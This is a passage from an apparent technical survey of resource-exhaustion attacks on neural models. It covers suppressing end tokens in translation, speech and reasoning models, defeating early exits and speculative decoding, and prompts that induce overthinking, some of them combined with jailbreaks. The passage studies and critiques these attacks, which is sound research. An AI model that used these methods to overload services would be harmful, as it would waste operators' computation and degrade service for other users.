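A long output is not always an error. If a dense passage of 80 Chinese tokens has a Russian translation of 180 tokens, and a short Chinese sentence of 13 tokens also produces 180, the decoder runs equally often for both.

Amplification distinguishes the dense passage from the short sentence because it compares each input with ordinary inputs of the same kind (here, the same length). In the United Nations data, the median Russian sentence has 2.25 times as many tokens as its Chinese source. The dense passage therefore takes about as many calls as expected for its length, and its amplification is 1. The short sentence would ordinarily produce about 29 tokens but produces 180, so its amplification is 180/29 = 6.2. Only the short sentence supports the first premise, which concerns inputs of equal size.

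Yet the short sentence may also be benign. One Chinese–Russian pair in ten has a ratio of 5 or more, and the highest ratio is 13.75, almost exactly that of this example. Very short sources and wrongly matched pairs probably account for many of the extreme values. For French–English, the median is 1.10 and the maximum 3.00, so natural variation can produce an amplification of at most 2.7. An output six times the expected length is therefore much stronger evidence of an attack in French–English than in Chinese–Russian.

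To allow for natural variation, Feng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the extra calls exceed λ times the spread among ordinary inputs of the same length. With λ = 3, 72% of the altered inputs passed. They define the spread as the mean squared error, but they cite the rule that 99.73% of cases fall within three standard deviations in a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10 tokens, the mean squared error is 100, and an attack would have to add more than 300 tokens, which is impossible under a cap of 200. They may well have used the standard deviation instead.

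Zhang and colleagues classify long outputs by whether the extra text still serves the task and whether the model is still on course to stop. The translation of the dense passage meets both conditions, but Zhang and colleagues group *LLMEffiChecker* with attacks that cause "unbounded drift", in which the model no longer stops normally. To apply this distinction, an operator would have to examine the text as well as measure its length.

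Someone who wants to overload the server could create the same load by sending dense passages, but they would have to send about six times as much text for the same number of decoder calls. If the service charges by input length, they would also pay six times as much.

### Missing the end token with no attacker

Models sometimes fail to stop on their own, and the best-studied cause is self-reinforcing repetition, which the LingoLoop attack exploits. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that as the sentence "Answer is A" was repeated more times in the context, the probability that the model would write "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

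After each copy, the model could emit the end token or start another copy, and the first word of the next copy becomes more probable every time. Under greedy decoding, the loop continues as long as the copied token is the most probable one at each step. Sampling can break the loop. If each copied token has a probability of 0.99, a ten-token sentence repeats in full about nine times in ten, and the loop lasts around 100 tokens on average. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that sampling weakens the effect, which remains strong under greedy decoding.

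A second disadvantage of greedy decoding is that it tends to produce sentences with a high initial probability, which reinforce themselves more strongly, according to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). The paper proposes a training method that penalises repetition, but even with it, about 3% of the sentences in generated text were repeats, compared with 0.01% in text written by people.

Researchers measure failures to stop with the non-termination ratio, the share of outputs that have not ended after a set number of tokens. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) applies it to the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. With greedy decoding and a limit of 500 tokens, many outputs reached or nearly reached the limit, although the human-written continuations did not. "Incomplete" decoding means considering only some of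 the vocabulary at each step. If the software samples from the 50 most probable tokens and the end token always ranks 51st, the output never ends, even though the end token's probability is never zero. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) describes a redesigned model that avoids this under the common decoding methods.

Unusual inputs are another likely cause. Koehn (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural translation systems given text unlike their training data "completely sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", producing smooth sentences that have little to do with the source. A decoder that no longer follows the source loses its best guide to when the translation is complete, although Koehn did not measure the effect on length. Zhang and colleagues cite work suggesting that unusual inputs lead to loops because a model that can't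 find a plausible continuation repeats earlier text.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers can produce long runs of words that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucination. The clearest figures come from a study of deliberate attacks. Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SlothSpeech*, tested three recognisers, Speech2Text, Speech2Text2 and Whisper, on three public collections of recordings. All three write tokens until an end token appears. (Another common design, CTC, writes a fixed number of tokens and removes the surplus, so an attacker can't lengthen its output in this way.)

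At least one unaltered recording in the OpenSLR collection made Speech2Text run to the cap of 1,001 tokens. Whisper's longest transcript on the same collection had 48 tokens, so most of those 1,001 can't have been speech. Speech2Text averaged 91 tokens on OpenSLR and 22 on each of the other two collections. If a typical OpenSLR recording also needs 22, and the excess comes entirely from runs that hit the cap, the share of such runs is

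(91 − 22) / (1,001 − 22) = 7%.

That small share would account for about three-quarters of all decoder calls on the collection, even without an attacker. Random noise can also cause such a run. On the VCTK collection, it raised the longest Speech2Text output from 199 tokens to 1,001, and the change in the average suggests that about one recording in a hundred had such a run.

Haque and colleagues used white-box access and up to 100 rounds of gradient steps. A recording is a long list of numbers, so an attacker can alter it gradually, as with an image. Their objective rewards a lower score for the end token and penalises larger changes to the recording. The table gives averages for the version of the attack that limits the largest change at any point in the recording.

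| Recordings | Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, random noise | Tokens, attack | Latency, original | Latency, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Speech2Text | 22 | 22 | 1,001 | 0.22 s | 8.75 s |
| LibriSpeech | Speech2Text2 | 24 | 29 | 430 | 0.57 s | 10.73 s |
| LibriSpeech | Whisper | 23 | 23 | 43 | 0.38 s | 0.63 s |
| OpenSLR | Speech2Text | 91 | 103 | 1,001 | 0.93 s | 8.78 s |
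| OpenSLR | Speech2Text2 | 24 | 12 | 293 | 0.89 s | 13.57 s |
| OpenSLR | Whisper | 22 | 20 | 38 | 0.38 s | 0.62 s |
| VCTK | Speech2Text | 22 | 33 | 1,000 | 0.24 s | 9.96 s |
| VCTK | Speech2Text2 | 18 | 12 | 207 | 0.72 s | 9.60 s |
| VCTK | Whisper | 18 | 18 | 33 | 0.31 s | 0.51 s |

Speech2Text reached the output cap on almost every altered recording, and its latency on LibriSpeech rose 40-fold. Speech2Text2 might have done worse on the last two collections with a higher cap, but Haque and colleagues set it to 500 there because longer outputs overloaded their GPU. Whisper's transcripts less than doubled in length on average, although one reached 441 tokens. Haque and colleagues don't explain why Whisper was affected so much less. They also measured only the size of the alterations, which was similar to that of the random noise, and didn't test whether listeners noticed them.

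### Models that answer in speech

Some newer models take in speech and reply in speech, without first converting it to text. Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, attacked two such models, LFM2.5-Audio (1.5 billion parameters) and Fun-Audio-Chat (8 billion). The attack alters only the parts of a recording that contain a voice, because added noise is easier to hear in silence. It changes the recording by at most 0.0001 at any point. If the recording is on the usual scale from −1 to 1, that is about three of the 32,768 steps on each side of zero in CD-quality sound.

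Two attacks designed for text worked only moderately well when converted to speech. They made replies 2.5 to 2.8 times as long as normal and reached the cap of 1,024 tokens in 29% to 48% of cases. The altered recordings reached the cap in 87% of cases on LFM2.5-Audio, where the average reply grew from 198 to 942 tokens, and in 84% on Fun-Audio-Chat, where it grew from 214 to 920.

Much of the extra output was silence. An AI judge rated the quality of the replies' text 4.75 out of 5, so a user might hear a sensible answer and then a long pause while the model kept generating tokens.

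Cheng and colleagues combine four objectives, but most of the attack's success comes from suppressing the end token. Removing that objective lowered the success rate in one test from 84% to 12%, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most 5 percentage points. One of the others is meant to bring the expected reply length close to the cap. It multiplies each step number by the probability of stopping at exactly that step, calculated as in PonderNet, and adds up the results. This sum leaves out runs that reach the cap without stopping. With a constant stopping probability of 0.0001 per step and a cap of 1,024, the true average is 973 tokens, but the sum is only 49. If implemented as the paper describes, this objective would work against the attack when it was close to succeeding. That may be why it adds so little, unless the software calculates the length differently from the paper.

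## Inputs that switch off early exits and other shortcuts

Early exits, learned halting and speculative decoding save time because most inputs don't need the model's full computation. An attacker can alter an input so that these shortcuts rarely or never apply. The model can then take much longer than usual to produce an answer, even if the answer is of normal length.

The most an attacker can gain depends on how much the shortcut normally saves. If it saves a share s of the full computation on ordinary inputs, an input that gets no saving costs

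A = 1 / (1 − s)

times as much as an ordinary one. A saving of 50% allows an amplification of 2, and a saving of 90% allows 10. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes the same limit for sponge examples on chips that skip zeros.

### Flattening the prediction at every exit

Ordinary attacks, which aim for wrong answers, don't stop a network from exiting early, because the wrong answers usually have high enough confidence to pass the exit threshold. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tried such an attack on an early-exit version of MobileNet, a small image network. The attack cut accuracy from 87% to 3%, and the network exited even earlier than before.

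Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes the network unsure at every exit. If there are m classes and exit i gives class j the probability F_i(j), the attacker minimises the sum over all exits of

−(1/m) × [log F_i(1) + log F_i(2) + … + log F_i(m)].

With two classes, an exit that gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds 2.31 to this sum, and an exit that gives an even split adds 0.69, the smallest possible amount. An even split has the lowest confidence and the highest entropy, so it fails both usual exit tests. The attack uses projected gradient descent to find the changes and alters each pixel value by at most 0.03.

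Hong and colleagues use a measure called efficacy to describe how well a network uses its exits. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have exited by each fraction of the network's full computation. This area is roughly the average share of computation saved. For example, if four images exit after 20%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the full computation, the average is 45% and the area is 0.55.

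The experiments used MSDNet, a network designed for early exits, and three ordinary networks with added exits. The test images came from two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The table covers three of the four networks, with thresholds that lower accuracy by at most 5%. The last two columns convert efficacy into approximate amplification.

| Network and images | Efficacy, ordinary | Efficacy, tailored attack | Efficacy, universal attack | Amplification, tailored | Amplification, universal |
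|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A tailored attack, which computes a separate change for each image, removed 90% to 100% of the efficacy. A universal attack adds one fixed pattern to every image. The paper's introduction reports an efficacy loss of 5% to 45% from universal patterns, but the results section reports 3% to 21% for a pattern that works on all images and 8% to 50% for one aimed at a single class. Random noise removed at most 3%.

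The percentage of efficacy lost doesn't reliably show how much computation an attack adds. On CIFAR-10, the universal pattern reduced MSDNet's efficacy by only about 4%, and Hong and colleagues call the network fairly resilient. But MSDNet normally uses so little computation that its average use still rose by over a third, from 0.11 to 0.15 of a full pass. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 lost about 20% of its efficacy, but its computation rose by only 13%.

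The tailored attack also cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 13%. Hong and colleagues avoided most of this loss by changing the target from equal probabilities for all classes to a distribution that slightly favours the correct one. Accuracy stayed at 81%, and efficacy fell to 0.02. With ten classes, for example, a probability of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others gives the right answer at every exit without passing a confidence threshold.

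### When the attack is worth its cost

Making a tailored image takes several forward and backward passes through the network, but the victim wastes less than one forward pass each time it processes the image. An attacker who wants to waste the victim's computation therefore has to reuse the image many times or use a universal pattern, which has a much smaller effect.

The attack slows a system more when the shortcut avoids something slower than computation, such as a network round trip. Hong and colleagues consider a small device that runs the first part of MSDNet itself and sends an image to a cloud server only if the first exit's confidence is too low. The round trip takes about 11 milliseconds. On CIFAR-10 the device normally sends 5% of images, so the average delay is about 0.5 milliseconds. DeepSloth made it send 96%, which raised the average delay roughly twentyfold, to about 11 milliseconds.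 On Tiny ImageNet the device normally sends 67% of images, so the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds.

According to the paper's abstract, the attack amplifies latency by 1.5 to 5 times in this setting. That figure compares the delay added for the victim with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image, so it isn't an amplification in the sense used here.

### Attacks from outside, and training against them

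Attackers without the victim's weights can make the images on a substitute network. Images made on MSDNet lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.63, an amplification of about 1.6, compared with 4.3 for a white-box attack. Images made on VGG-16 hardly affected MSDNet, whose efficacy fell from 0.89 to 0.87. A substitute with the victim's own design did better, lowering efficacy to 0.45 with half of the victim's training data and to 0.66 with a tenth. Even a substitute trained for a different set of 100 classes lowered it to 0.63.

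Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, is the usual defence against attacks that cause wrong answers. Hong and colleagues conclude that it gives limited protection against slowdowns. The best version, trained on DeepSloth images, had an efficacy of 0.74 on ordinary images and 0.44 under attack. That is an amplification of about 2.2, roughly half that of the undefended network, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89% to 72%. Protection against slowdowns also weakened as protection against wrong answers improved. When they trained on both kinds of attack, efficacy under DeepSloth was only 0.33.

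### Gates, halting scores and solvers

Some networks skip layers without an intermediate classifier. In SkipNet, small gates decide for each block of layers whether to run it. *ILFO* (Haque, 2020) was the first attack on the energy use of such networks. It uses their intermediate outputs to estimate how much computation an image will cause, and searches for a small change that increases it. Researchers usually report the share of the saved computation that an attack restores:

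(C_attack − C_ordinary) / (C_full − C_ordinary).

ILFO restored up to 100% of the saved computation. *GradAuto* reports that on SkipNet it restored an average of over 84% on CIFAR-10 and over 81% on ImageNet. The SkipNet that Hong and colleagues used saves about half of the full computation on CIFAR-10. If ILFO restores 84% of that saving, the computation rises from 0.5 to 0.92 of a full pass, or about 1.8 times as much. DeepSloth images made on MSDNet also partly worked on this SkipNet, even though it has no early exits, and reduced its saving from 50% to 32%.

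ILFO also attacked a network with learned halting, the spatially adaptive version of ACT. Lowering the early halting scores at one position of the image keeps that position active for longer. A later attack, *GradMDM* (2023), restored almost 100% of the saved computation on average, on both SkipNet and the halting network. Even so, the added computation is limited on the halting network, which saves only 28% to 44% at the settings tested for object detection. An attack can therefore multiply its computation by at most 1.4 to 1.8.

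According to *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026), ILFO was unstable on networks that vary how many channels each layer uses (their width). A change that opens one gate can close another. GradAuto balances the gates' gradients to reduce this conflict.

Neural ODEs vary their computation through the number of steps a numerical solver takes. The network describes how its internal state changes continuously, and the solver calculates the result in steps that are shorter where the state changes quickly. In *AntiNODE*, Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered inputs so that the solver needed more steps. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* gives the largest increase in latency as 335%, or 4.35 times the ordinary latency. The limit is the maximum number of steps the operator sets, since the solver has no last layer.

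The survey also describes EREBA, a black-box attack that trains a separate model to predict how much energy an input will use, then uses that model to search for inputs that use a lot. The reported increase of up to 2,000% means 21 times the ordinary energy. In a network that uses a fixed amount of energy when it runs in full, this is possible only if the ordinary input uses less than 5% of that amount, so the figure probably describes an extreme case.

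### Early exits in language models

Early-exit versions of BERT and similar models classify text, for example by judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Earlier studies found these models harder to trick into wrong answers than ordinary ones. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023) points out that this is weak evidence about their speed, and presents an attack that slows them down.

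*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called WAFFLE that, like DeepSloth, pushes the prediction at every exit towards an even split between the possible labels. WAFFLE deletes each word in turn to find the influential ones, then replaces those with synonyms until the predictions are close enough to even. Many successful changes made the subject and verb disagree or altered a name.

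The stronger version lowered the efficacy of DeeBERT, which uses a confidence test, from about 0.35 to between 0.09 and 0.22, depending on the task. The efficacy of PABEE, which exits when several classifiers in a row agree, fell from between 0.24 and 0.37 to between 0.05 and 0.17. These models save only about a third of their computation without the attack, so the amplification is 1.2 to 1.5. Accuracy usually fell too, and in one test on DeeBERT it dropped from 82% to 61%.

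Coalson and colleagues treat this version as black-box, but its score uses the prediction at every internal exit, which a public service would not normally return. An outsider would have to alter texts using another model and rely on them working on the target. Coalson and colleagues report that altered texts do transfer between models and exit methods. Adversarial training again failed as a defense. Having ChatGPT rewrite the text before BERT processed it removed the changes, but running a large chat model on every sentence would use far more computation than BERT's early exits save.

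### How speculative decoding works

Large language models commonly use a different shortcut, speculative decoding. A small, fast model, the drafter, predicts the next few tokens. The large model, the target, then checks them by computing its own prediction at every position in a single pass. The target normally needs a separate pass for each new token, and checking the whole draft often takes little longer than one such pass.

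Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on" and the drafter proposes five tokens, "the mat and fell asleep". With greedy decoding, the check compares each drafted token with the target's own choice, from left to right:

- If the target agrees with all five, the software keeps them. The same pass also shows the target's choice for the token after "asleep", so one pass yields six tokens.
- If the target agrees with "the" but would have written "sofa" next, the software keeps "the", replaces "mat" with "sofa" and discards "and fell asleep", which depended on the wrong word. The pass yields two tokens.
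- If the target rejects the first word, the pass yields only the target's own replacement for it.

Speculative decoding produces the same text as the target model would produce alone. If each draft token takes 5% as long as a target pass, a round with five draft tokens takes as long as 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 target passes. Generation is then 6/1.25 = 4.8 times as fast as ordinary decoding if each round yields six tokens, and 1.6 times as fast if it yields two. If each round yields only one token, the factor is 0.8, so speculative decoding is slower than ordinary decoding.

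When the software picks tokens at random, it accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the target's probability for the token and q is the drafter's. If the drafter gives a token 0.8 and the target gives it 0.4, the software accepts it half the time. If the drafter's probability is no higher than the target's, the software always accepts the token, so it rejects only tokens whose probability the drafter overestimates.

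### Making the two models disagree

Three preprints from 2026 describe attacks that append a short suffix to the input so that the target rejects more of the draft. All three use white-box access to the target to search for the suffix, but afterwards the attacker only has to submit text.

Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, minimise the expected number of accepted draft tokens. If r_i is the probability of accepting token i once the software has accepted all the earlier ones, this number is

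r_1 + r_1 r_2 + r_1 r_2 r_3 + …

Early drafted tokens have the most effect on how many tokens a pass yields. With five drafted tokens and every r equal to 0.8, a pass yields 3.7 tokens on average, including the target's own. Lowering only the last r to 0.2 reduces this to 3.4, while lowering only the first to 0.2 reduces it to 1.7. The attack has two versions. Speedbump-P estimates each r from the target's probability for the drafted token. Speedbump-D uses the overlap between the two models' predictions, so it also needs the drafter's full probabilities.

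*Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searches for a suffix that lowers the log-probability the target model gives to the drafted tokens, and rejects any suffix that moves the target's predictions more than a set distance from normal. These goals conflict because a good drafter proposes what the target would have written anyway. *Mistletoe* therefore removes from each search step the part that would most directly change the target's predictions.

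The third attack, ADSD, comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*. It maximises the sum over all tokens of

q × max(0, log q − log p),

which counts only tokens on which the drafter is overconfident, with a penalty for changing the target's predictions.

| Attack | Suffix | Target models | Fewer tokens per target pass | Loss of speed |
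|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedbump-P | 20 tokens, one for each task | Vicuna-13B | 10% to 43% | 12% to 37% |
| Mistletoe | 20 tokens, one for each prompt | Vicuna-7B and 13B | 27% to 29% | 48% to 52% |
| ADSD | 5 tokens, one for all prompts | Qwen2.5-14B | 39% | 36% |

The ranges for the first two attacks are averages over several decoding methods on different tasks, and ADSD's figures are for mathematics problems. The largest losses were on EAGLE-3, a recent method whose drafter uses the target's internal state. Speedbump-P reduced EAGLE-3's speed-up on news summaries from 3.4 to 1.42, and the target made 3.2 times as many passes per token. ADSD cut the speed of an EAGLE-3 system by 77%, an amplification of 4.3.

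Mistletoe's timings are harder to trust than its token counts. A target pass takes at least as long with speculative decoding as without it, so the speed-up can't exceed the number of tokens per pass. Yet Sun and colleagues report that one method normally gives a 3.26-fold speed-up with 2.48 tokens per pass, and several other results also exceed this limit. If speed falls roughly in proportion to tokens per pass, as Jones and colleagues found, Mistletoe's true loss of speed would be nearer 28% than 50%.

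ADSD's reported times raise a similar question. Wang and colleagues report that the time per answer rose by 62.3%, but multiplying their times by their speeds implies about 2,100 tokens per answer, four times the stated cap of 512. On programming problems, the time rose by 141.8% while speed fell by only 30.5%, so most of that increase must come from longer answers. The drop in tokens per second is therefore the better measure of the attack's effect on speculative decoding.

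### Whether the answers stay normal

A slowdown that leaves the answer intact would be hard to notice. In one of Mistletoe's tests, perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 2.5 to 49.2, although the abstract claims that the attack preserves output quality. Mistletoe also set a loose limit on changes to the target model's predictions. For mathematics problems, the limit was a KL divergence of 5, which, with natural logarithms, allows the tokens the model would normally choose to become about 150 times less likely on a typical step.

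Jones and colleagues tested the trade-off by adding a penalty for changing the target's predictions. In most configurations, the strongest penalty recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but undid 66% to 95% of the reduction in tokens per pass. Their explanation is that the suffix works mostly by making the target write something unusual, which the drafter then predicts badly. ADSD is better evidence that a slowdown can be hidden, because accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%, but the same suffix ruined news summaries.

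### What an outsider can achieve

Speedbump-P's suffixes often worked on other drafters for the same target, but kept only 12% to 43% of their effect on a different target, even within the Vicuna family. Speedbump-D's suffixes worked on a different target if the drafter stayed the same. Jones and colleagues therefore think the attack is unlikely to work on closed or unknown models as it stands. They suggest that response timing, which can also leak private data, might guide a search on a live service. ADSD faces a further obstacle because, as they point out, its reported prompt places the suffix after the marker that opens the model's turn, where an ordinary user can't usually write.

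The second premise, that an outsider can find or make inputs that require extra computation, therefore holds for early exits and speculative decoding mainly when the model is public or the attacker can build a close substitute. These inputs also add less computation than those that lengthen an output. They can force at most the full computation of a model without the shortcut, plus a small overhead for drafting, whereas a long output can continue up to a length cap that operators often set at ten or more times the usual length.

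Tailored inputs can overload a service at the expected number of requests if the operator bought hardware for the average computation instead of the full one. The early-exit VGG-16, for example, uses 0.23 of a full pass on an ordinary CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a tailored one. If the operator has 20% more capacity than ordinary traffic needs, the service reaches its limit when 6% of its images are tailored. To be safe, it would need over four times the capacity that ordinary traffic uses. Early exits would then save energy and waiting time but would not reduce the hardware needed.

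The two kinds of slowdown may also multiply. Jones and colleagues note that combining a suffix that doubles the time per token with one that makes the output ten times as long could make a request take twenty times as long, although they did not test this. They also ran only one request at a time. Servers that process many requests together gain less from speculative decoding, so losing that gain would slow them less, but the computation spent on rejected drafts could also slow other users' requests.

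## Reasoning models that can be made to think too long

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, using reasoning tokens that each need their own decoder call. A special token usually marks the end of the reasoning, followed by the answer and the end token. The model has therefore learned both when to stop reasoning and when to end its answer, and most of the decoder calls normally happen during the reasoning.

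The number of reasoning tokens depends on the content of the input, so reasoning is a form of adaptive computation. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) measured this number for o1, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. On factual questions that came with about 7,300 tokens of web text, o1 wrote 570 reasoning tokens on average. On murder mysteries of about 1,200 tokens, it wrote 1,300. The visible answers were 50 to 70 tokens long in both cases.

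Long reasoning is often useful because the model can find a mistake and go back to the last correct step. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-Thinking averaged 634 tokens on simple arithmetic word problems and 3,618 on competition mathematics.

Models also reason at length when there is no need, which researchers call overthinking. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites long, repetitive reasoning about a sum as simple as 2 + 3. Leaving a necessary fact out of a question can have the same effect. On the arithmetic problems, this raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 202 tokens to 2,319 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 455 to 380.

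An attacker can cause overthinking by sending the input directly or by planting text where someone else's model will read it. The token count alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because a model may spend 4,000 reasoning tokens on a proof that needs them or on a child's homework problem that is missing a number.

### From suppressed end tokens to ordinary requests

The first attacks on large language models had the same objective as attacks on captioners. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to search for whole prompts that make the end token unlikely. They searched over embeddings, then converted them into real tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting outputs are nearly as long as the model can handle.

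AutoDoS, introduced by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Crabs*, needs only black-box access. It builds a tree of related sub-questions and expands the tree into one very demanding request. The request is readable but long. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, AutoDoS prompts had about 2,500 tokens and produced average outputs of 8,200 to 11,200 tokens, depending on the type of problem.

To compare black-box attacks on equal terms, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, built a benchmark. Its main measure, the over-generation factor, is

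L / C,

where L is the length of the output and C is the model's context window, the number of tokens it can normally take into account at once. The benchmark also records the share of outputs at least one, two or four windows long, and the stall rate, which is the share of outputs that reach the length cap without an end token.

One of its two attacks, EOGen, uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts of three to seven English words. The other, RL-GOAL, uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes up to 64 tokens of text meant to elicit an output of a chosen length. The table shows RL-GOAL's results, with amplification calculated from the average lengths.

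| Model | Tokens without the attack | Tokens with the attack | Amplification | Over-generation factor | Stall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 1,477 | 8,342 | 5.6 | 2.04 | 28.7% |
| Llama-2 chat, 13 billion parameters | 369 | 2,055 | 5.6 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 4.1 | 2.70 | 46.0% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 1,671 | 3,113 | 1.9 | 1.52 | 0.3% |

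The attack multiplied the output of the 13-billion-parameter model and the smaller Llama by the same factor, 5.6. Manu and colleagues call the larger model comparatively robust, but its over-generation factor is a quarter of the smaller model's because it writes less to begin with. A factor based on the context window shows how close an output comes to the model's limits, but is a poor measure of how much work the attacker has added.

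The paper claims that EOGen's prompts produce longer outputs than every comparison method on all three models tested, but the advantage is clear only for Phi-3-mini. On DeepSeek-Coder, EOGen's prompts gave an average factor of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for random short strings of words.

*NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that instructions that read naturally but set an impractical, pointless task can make a model write far too much. An attacker therefore often doesn't need an unnatural input to disturb the stopping decision, though most of the attacks described above assume one is necessary. The researchers started with a hand-picked set of such instructions, used several language models working together to produce more, and found excessive generation across a wide range of commercial and open models. Combining the instructions with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting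 round a model's safety training, made the effect stronger.

If a plain request is enough, the second premise holds without any search, since an outsider can simply ask for something that takes a long time to run. But amplification then becomes hard to define. A model that writes ten thousand lines on request has an amplification of 1 when measured against similar requests, as does the translator given a dense passage. The operator has to decide whether to accept the task, which is a different problem from repairing a stopping rule that has failed.

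The benchmark gives some independent support for the claim about natural requests. Phi-3-mini's over-generation factor was 0.96 when the prompt explicitly asked for endless text, compared with 0.27 for ordinary instructions and 1.39 for EOGen. The explicit request had no such effect on DeepSeek-Coder.

### ThinkTrap

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks commercial services with a search guided only by the length of the reply, as in *ChronoPatch*. The embeddings of a 20-token prompt contain tens of thousands of numbers, far too many to search without gradients, so ThinkTrap searches over a list of only 20 numbers. A fixed random matrix turns the list into embeddings, and the software replaces each embedding with the nearest token from a public model's vocabulary. The attacker submits the resulting text, which makes little sense to a reader, and records the length of the reply.

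The optimiser draws a batch of number lists from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps those that gave the longest replies, and moves the distribution towards them. It also stretches the distribution along the directions in which the successful lists differ, so that the next batch varies more along them.

Li and colleagues tested eight models in June and July 2025, with outputs capped at 4,096 tokens. On four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the search used about 10,000 output tokens before an output reached the cap. At the prices of the time, this cost about 10 cents on Gemini and 2 cents on DeepSeek-R1. On the other four, the search took up to 100,000 tokens.

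A budget of 10,000 tokens leaves very little room for a search, since a single reply at the cap uses two-fifths of it. Much of the effect on those four models probably comes from the nonsense prompts themselves, and the optimiser probably adds less than its design suggests. The cap is also low for a reasoning model. Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618 tokens on ordinary competition problems, so a reply of 4,096 tokens shows that a short prompt can cause a lot of computation, but not that the computation is extreme.

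ThinkTrap also worked on Llama 3.2, which doesn't reason before answering. It failed on Llama 2, and Li and colleagues suggest this was because early models couldn't write long enough outputs. But RL-GOAL got more than 8,000 tokens on average from one version of Llama 2, so this explanation can't be right for every version.

Li and colleagues tested whether their prompts transfer between models. They made the prompts for a version of Llama that developers had trained further on text from DeepSeek-R1. On other Llama models, including much larger ones, the same prompts produced fewer than 800 tokens. On models with different architectures that had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, they often produced more than 800 tokens and sometimes more than 4,096. The weakness seems to come largely from how that later training affects when models stop, and less from their architecture.

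### Mixing up mathematics problems

The genetic search in *Inducing Overthink* changes the logic of a question, whereas ThinkTrap treats the prompt as a string of numbers. The search splits each mathematics problem into a list of premises and a final question, then creates new problems from a pool of ten. Two problems can swap their questions, so that one describes a train and then asks about apples, or they can swap a single premise. Random changes delete a premise or add one from elsewhere.

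Wang and colleagues score each new problem on the length of the model's response and on how often the response contains words that signal hesitation or self-correction. They rescale both measures to the same range and take a weighted average. Five generations of ten problems each take about 60 queries. The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

| Model | Problems | Ordinary | With a premise missing | Genetic search | Amplification by the search |
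|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Simple arithmetic | 202 | 2,319 | 3,589 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Simple arithmetic | 634 | 2,231 | 5,447 | 8.6 |
| o3 | Simple arithmetic | 239 | 620 | 3,346 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple arithmetic | 455 | 380 | 594 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Competition mathematics | 355 | 4,323 | 8,817 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Competition mathematics | 3,618 | 7,184 | 13,007 | 3.6 |
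| o3 | Competition mathematics | 416 | 1,177 | 1,618 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Competition mathematics | 2,889 | 8,043 | 12,147 | 4.2 |

The paper's headline factor of 26.1 compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response under attack with its longest response to an ordinary problem. The averages are better evidence, but they also favour the attack. The attack averages come from the last generation of the search, after it had discarded most of the problems that produced short responses, while the ordinary problems were not selected for response length.

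The length of ordinary responses also varies between experiments. In a second experiment on simple arithmetic, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 685 tokens on ordinary problems, more than three times the 202 in the table. That experiment evolved problems on a small open model and then sent them to larger ones. On DeepSeek-R1, the evolved problems produced 2,475 tokens, 3.6 times the new baseline and 12 times the old one. The problems transferred by either measure, so an attacker can do most of the searching on a cheap model.

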